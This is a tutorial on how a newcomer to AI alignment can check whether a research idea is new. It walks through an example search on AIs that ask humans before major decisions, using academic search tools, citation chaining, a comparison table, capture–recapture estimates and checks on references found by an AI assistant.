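Claude also rated each paper's novelty, but the user advised against putting much weight on the ratings. A newcomer shouldn't use them to decide whether their own idea is new.

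Scry lets a language model such as Claude search forum posts and arXiv papers by meaning. A user can give Scry a post and ask which authors or papers are closest. It suits a newcomer who has written a paragraph about their idea, since they can use that paragraph as the query.

The model that interprets the results can still get them wrong. In one exchange, someone used Scry and reported that AI accounted for 99% of tagged posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, weighted by votes. A reader doubted this because the four most popular posts were about other subjects. The poster agreed that the figure was wrong and blamed the model, not the database.

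### General academic search tools

General search tools cover the robotics, dialogue and learning-theory papers that alignment collections often leave out, and their coverage goes back well before 2020. Google Scholar searches the full text of many papers, so it can find phrases that don't appear in an abstract. Its "cited by" links lead from a paper to later ones that cite it, and Arb Research used these links to look for critiques.

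Semantic Scholar, a free index from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), lists a paper's references and the later papers that cite it, and suggests related work. Ai2 Paper Finder, released in 2025, accepts requests in ordinary sentences. It uses a language model to turn the request into searches, follow citations and select the papers that fit. Someone who doesn't know the term "active reward learning" could describe a robot that decides when to ask its owner a question.

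All three tools are much weaker on forum posts. A newcomer who used only them could find the formal paper on riggable learning but would probably miss Armstrong and Shah's debate about whether an AI needs human values to know when to ask.

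## A worked literature search and what would show that an idea is new

The search below starts from the newcomer's two-sentence proposal: "An AI checks with humans before it makes any major decision. It uses their answers to update its beliefs about what is desirable." The proposal is short enough to paste into a search box and specific enough to compare with a paper.

### Searching in plain words

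Searching arXiv with the two sentences returned eight papers, two of them useful. The top result, *SpecEval* (2025), tests whether language models follow their developers' written rules. It probably matched because one of its test questions is whether AI should make important decisions instead of humans. The second, *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), includes a fictional AI that can consult ethicists and other experts "before taking any action". This is very close to the proposal, but it is one line in a test scenario, and the paper does not build or analyse such an AI. The third, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), is about public input into a model's principles.

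A search can match all the right words and still return papers in which humans consult the AI, rather than the AI consulting humans. Two results had the roles reversed in this way. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), people learn when to rely on a machine's prediction, and in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026), a person puts questions to a superintelligent AI.

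One of the two useful papers, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), includes "deference to humans" among its research directions. It points out that an AI may have to work out what a person believes before it can interpret their decision. For example, Alice may be about to give Charlie penicillin because she doesn't know he is allergic to it.

The closest match, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), was sixth in the search results, so a newcomer who read only the top three would have missed it. The paper analyses assistance games and replies to a list of criticisms. One of these, which it concedes is still an open problem, is that an AI might not update its beliefs correctly, or at all, when people tell it what they prefer.

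Searching the open web for the same idea in plain words returned 18 results, but only about 12 different works. They included the Astral Codex Ten essay on assistance games, Schulman's *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, and Christiano's *Approval directed agents*, which appeared at three addresses. This step was useful mainly because it supplied the terms "assistance game" and "approval-directed".

### Searching in technical terms

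The next query was "Agent uncertain about the reward function queries a human mentor before irreversible actions and does Bayesian inference on the answers". All seven arXiv results were about agents that ask or defer. A paper by Cohen and Hutter ranked first, and the others included *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* and *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*.

Another was new to this subject. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe an agent whose actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but which believes that a reward as low as −L is possible. Once it has become used to high rewards, it has little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose. When the predicted value of its best plan falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. If L is 99, a 2% chance of getting −99 forever is enough to trigger this, because the plan is then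 worth at most

0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 99 = −1

The mentor also takes over at random times, less and less often, so the agent can learn from the mentor's actions. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent acting alone will never be the first to cause a given event that a short program can detect. The agent also avoids harmless new events, and nobody can compute it exactly.

A web search in technical terms found three more papers. *When to Ask for Help*, by Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, studies robots that request human intervention around states they can't recover from alone, such as when an arm has pushed an object off a table. In *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, an agent asks for advice when it is unsure which action is best, mainly to learn faster. *Selecting Operator Queries Using Expected Myopic Gain*, by Cohn, Maxim and colleagues,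 comes much closer to the newcomer's two sentences. Its agent should ask for help when deciding alone risks surprising and disappointing its human operator. The agent uses a Bayesian method to model its own uncertainty and how each possible answer would help.

Technical terms also change the question slightly. Here "major decision" became "irreversible action", and "humans" became a "mentor", who usually demonstrates an action instead of giving an opinion. Finding work on important but reversible decisions would require another query, perhaps with "value of information" in place of "irreversible".

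### Following references backwards

Citation chaining means following a paper's references to earlier work, then looking for later papers that cite the original. A good starting point is *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut et al., 2024), because it covers an agent that can make irreparable mistakes and can ask a person for help.

One sentence in its related-work section cites four papers that combine Bayesian inference with asking for help: Cohen and Hutter; Kosoy; Mindermann and colleagues; and *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) by Cohen, Catt and Hutter. The section also explains what five neighbouring papers lack. Three use Bayesian inference for safety without asking for help, and two address irreversibility without Bayesian inference. In one of those two, an agent that sees one state always come before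 another infers that it can't go back.

A related-work section like this is often more useful than a list of search results, because a specialist has already done some of the comparison.

Among the cited papers, Kosoy's credits the "ask for help" setting to Clouse (1997), as does her forum post *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Following references two steps back from 2024 therefore leads to work from 1997, whereas the oldest paper in the plain-words arXiv search was from 2020.

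This method finds only work that the authors knew about and chose to cite. The 2024 paper doesn't cite Cohn and colleagues, although their agent is closer to the newcomer's proposal than some of the works it does cite.

### Looking for later papers

Ordinary text search is a poor way to find papers that cite a given work. An arXiv query naming Plaut and his co-authors gave six results, five of which only shared words such as "mentor" or "help". One of those five, *Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training* (2026), is a study of careers in bioscience. A web search for citing papers gave 17 results, 12 of which were copies of the original paper.

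Another query turned up *Designing for Doubt* (2026), which argues that agents should sometimes abstain because, unlike a chatbot, they can't undo their actions by hedging afterwards. It is relevant, but you have to check its reference list to find out whether it cites the earlier paper. To find papers that do, it is better to start with the earlier paper's "cited by" list in Google Scholar or Semantic Scholar, which these services build from reference lists.

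The text searches did confirm one important citing paper. The 2024 paper ends with the open problem of whether an agent can earn high reward while also avoiding catastrophe. The 2025 follow-up by Plaut and colleagues proves that it can, under certain assumptions. A newcomer who read only the first paper might have spent months on a question that had already been answered.

*Golden Handcuffs* doesn't cite the 2024 paper, so a search through the papers that do would still miss it. Both papers cite Cohen and Hutter, so a search through the papers that cite that older work would find both. When several of the papers found cite the same early work, it is worth checking what else cites it.

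### Comparing each find with the idea

A paper can look like a match because it has the most striking part of an idea, even if it lacks the rest. Comparing each paper with the two sentences part by part helps avoid this mistake.

| Work | Does the AI ask while it works? | What makes it ask | What it learns | Main difference from the idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | An unfamiliar situation | Which action the mentor takes | It learns nothing about why the action is desirable |
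| Kosoy | Yes | An action it doesn't know to be safe | How the world works and how the advisor behaves | The designer supplies the reward function |
| Mindermann and colleagues | No, it asks at the design stage | The designer's schedule of questions | Which reward function is probably right | It makes no check before a major decision |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | Yes | A low predicted reward, or chance | How the world responds | The reward comes from outside |
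| *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* | Yes | An answer worth more than a threshold | What the person wants from the task | It covers one task, within a family the designer has defined |

The 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues has a clear rule for when to ask but lacks most of the second sentence of the idea. Mindermann and colleagues cover the second sentence but not the first. Finding both papers doesn't show that anyone has combined the two parts.

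The general proposal is not new, although a more specific version might be. The agent in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* learns what is desirable by handing some decisions to an advisor. The robot in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* also does everything in the two-sentence proposal on a small scale, if a "major decision" is one where the human's answer is worth the interruption.

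The paper by Cohn and colleagues may be an even better match, depending on whether its agent is uncertain about what the operator wants or about how the world works. A newcomer should read the full paper's definition of the agent's model before filling in a row for it.

### What would make a version new

A version is new if it has something important that none of the nearest matches has. It might remove an assumption, prove a stronger result or make the AI behave differently in some case that the newcomer can describe. Renaming the mentor wouldn't make a version new, but combining two known parts could, if the combination solves a problem that neither part solves alone.

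The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues is a good example of how to claim that an idea is new. They know of only two earlier papers, one by Kosoy and one by Maillard and colleagues, that use outside help to guarantee high reward when some actions are irreversible. They explain that both assume a limited number of possible situations, so an agent with enough time could ask about every one, while their own agent may never see the same situation twice. They also list five other differences.

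Some of those differences favour the earlier work, and including them makes the comparison much more convincing. Kosoy's agent can outperform its mentor, and a finite set of situations avoids the very large bounds in the 2025 paper. The 2025 paper also notes that a 2012 paper on recoverable mistakes has a bound with the same exponent as its own. It describes the first of its proof's three main steps as based on standard ideas and only the other two as technically new "to our knowledge".

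Suppose the newcomer adds that the assistant should learn *whom* to ask. After the manager wrongly says that nobody needs the archive, the assistant would take the next legal question to the legal department. Of the works in the table, only *Golden Handcuffs* has several mentors, and its agent doesn't learn which of them to consult. The addition may therefore be new, but it needs its own search. Ebtekar and Cohen's related-work section gives the term to search for, "learning to defer", and cites a 2025 survey on it.

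### When to stop

A single complete match shows that an idea isn't new, so someone checking the two-sentence version could stop searching at the robot. If no complete match turns up, a reasonable rule is to continue until a new query and a round of citation chaining both find nothing that would change the comparison table, because no single result can show that an idea is new.

By that rule, the search above isn't finished for a more specific version of the idea. The technical web search found the paper by Cohn and colleagues late, and its references and the papers that cite it would be the next place to look.

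Two searches can also give a rough estimate of how much is missing. Suppose one search finds 20 relevant works, another finds 15, and 10 appear in both. The first search found 10 of the second search's 15 works, or two-thirds. If it found two-thirds of all relevant works too, its 20 works are two-thirds of the total:

20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

The two searches together found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different works, so about five are missing. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations.

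The estimate assumes that a work found by the first search is no more likely than any other to appear in the second. Literature searches usually break this assumption, because both searches tend to find well-known papers that use the standard terms. Suppose there are 60 relevant works, but 30 of them are old robotics papers that neither search can reach. If the first search finds two-thirds of the other 30 and the second independently finds half, they find 20 and 15 works, with 10 in common. These are the same numbers as before, so the estimate is still 30, half the true total.

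It helps to make the searches as different as possible, for example by comparing a keyword search of robotics papers with a citation chain that starts from a forum post. The overlap also has to be large enough, because the estimate would be 150 with two shared works, 300 with one, and can't be calculated with none. Copies of a work have to be counted as one, since counting *Approval directed agents* three times because it has three addresses would distort every number in the calculation.

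### Checking what an AI assistant finds

An AI search assistant can run many queries and read far more papers than a newcomer has time for. It can also leave out relevant work, as Arb Research's language model did, or give a convincing reference to a paper that doesn't exist.

Error rates for one assistant may not apply to its successor, so a small test of the assistant you use is worthwhile. You can choose ten relevant works that you found without its help, including some old ones and some from outside alignment, then describe the idea without naming them and count how many the assistant finds. If it finds six, it is probably also missing many works you don't know about. Ten works are too few for a precise figure, but enough to show that an assistant never looks at robotics or forum posts.

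References need a separate check:

1. Search for the exact title and open the publisher's page or the paper itself. Another AI's answer doesn't count as confirmation.
2. Compare the authors, year and place of publication with the reference.
3. Find the passage that supports the claim, and read enough around it to see what it assumes.

Small discrepancies don't mean that a reference is invented. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, by Plaut and colleagues, was available in 2024, but its official record gives 2025, in volume 267 of the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*, pages 49537–49568. People also make citation mistakes. Ebtekar and Cohen's reference list gives the second author of "Safely interruptible agents", a real paper, as "M Armstrong" instead of Stuart Armstrong.

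The third check takes the longest and is the easiest to skip. An assistant could cite Plaut and colleagues correctly but wrongly claim that their agent learns human values. Even a paper's abstract can overstate its results, as Gulati and colleagues' does.

### Asking a forum or a researcher

People who know what an idea used to be called can recognise it when a search engine misses it. Newcomers are often reluctant to ask them. The person who started the *AGI Safety FAQ / all-dumb-questions-allowed thread* on LessWrong in 2022 admitted to being afraid of looking uninformed. Under the thread's rules, people didn't need to research a question before asking it, but they were asked to post each question in a separate comment. Anyone answering was supposed to summarise the answer as well as link to it, and not to berate people for doing too little research. A similar thread later that month was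 for half-baked ideas about AI safety.

Even where nobody requires a search, mentioning one makes the question much easier to answer. A good question states the idea, what you searched and the nearest match, then asks about the difference. For example:

> I'm considering an assistant that asks before it deletes anything it can't restore, and learns from the results whom to ask next time. I searched arXiv and the Alignment Forum for "asking for help", "active reward learning" and "learning to defer". The nearest match I found is *Golden Handcuffs*, which has several mentors but doesn't learn which one to consult. Do you know of any work that does?

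When writing to a researcher, it is best to choose someone whose paper is the nearest match and ask only about the difference. Someone who knows the field can answer that question with a title, while "Has anyone thought of an AI that asks people what they want?" would take an essay to answer properly. Even specialists leave room for correction. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* comments on how little theory exists for its setting and adds "please correct me if I'm wrong".

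Forum replies can provide leads, but they don't settle whether an idea is new. In the 2022 thread, someone asked why people expect an advanced AI to maximise a utility function, and the many replies disagreed with each other. If someone says "this is old", it helps to ask for a link and compare the linked work with the idea, as with any other find. If nobody replies, that may only mean that the right person didn't see the question.

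### What an empty search shows

An empty search shows only that one query found nothing in one collection on one day. Relevant work may use other words, be too recent, or be in a thesis, a comment or a language that the collection doesn't cover. The exact query, collection and date are worth recording so that others can see what the search could have found.

How much an empty result should change your mind depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that somebody has already studied your idea, and that your search would find such work half the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that earlier work exists after an empty search is

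(0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 67%

Earlier work is still twice as likely to exist as not. If a second, independent search of the same quality also found nothing, the chance that earlier work exists would fall to 50%. If the first search had been good enough to find existing work 90% of the time, its empty result alone would have lowered that chance to about 29%.

You can roughly judge a search by checking whether it finds papers you already know belong in the results. If a query about AI systems that ask people questions misses Mindermann and colleagues' paper in a collection that contains it, you can conclude very little from the query's failure to find your own idea.
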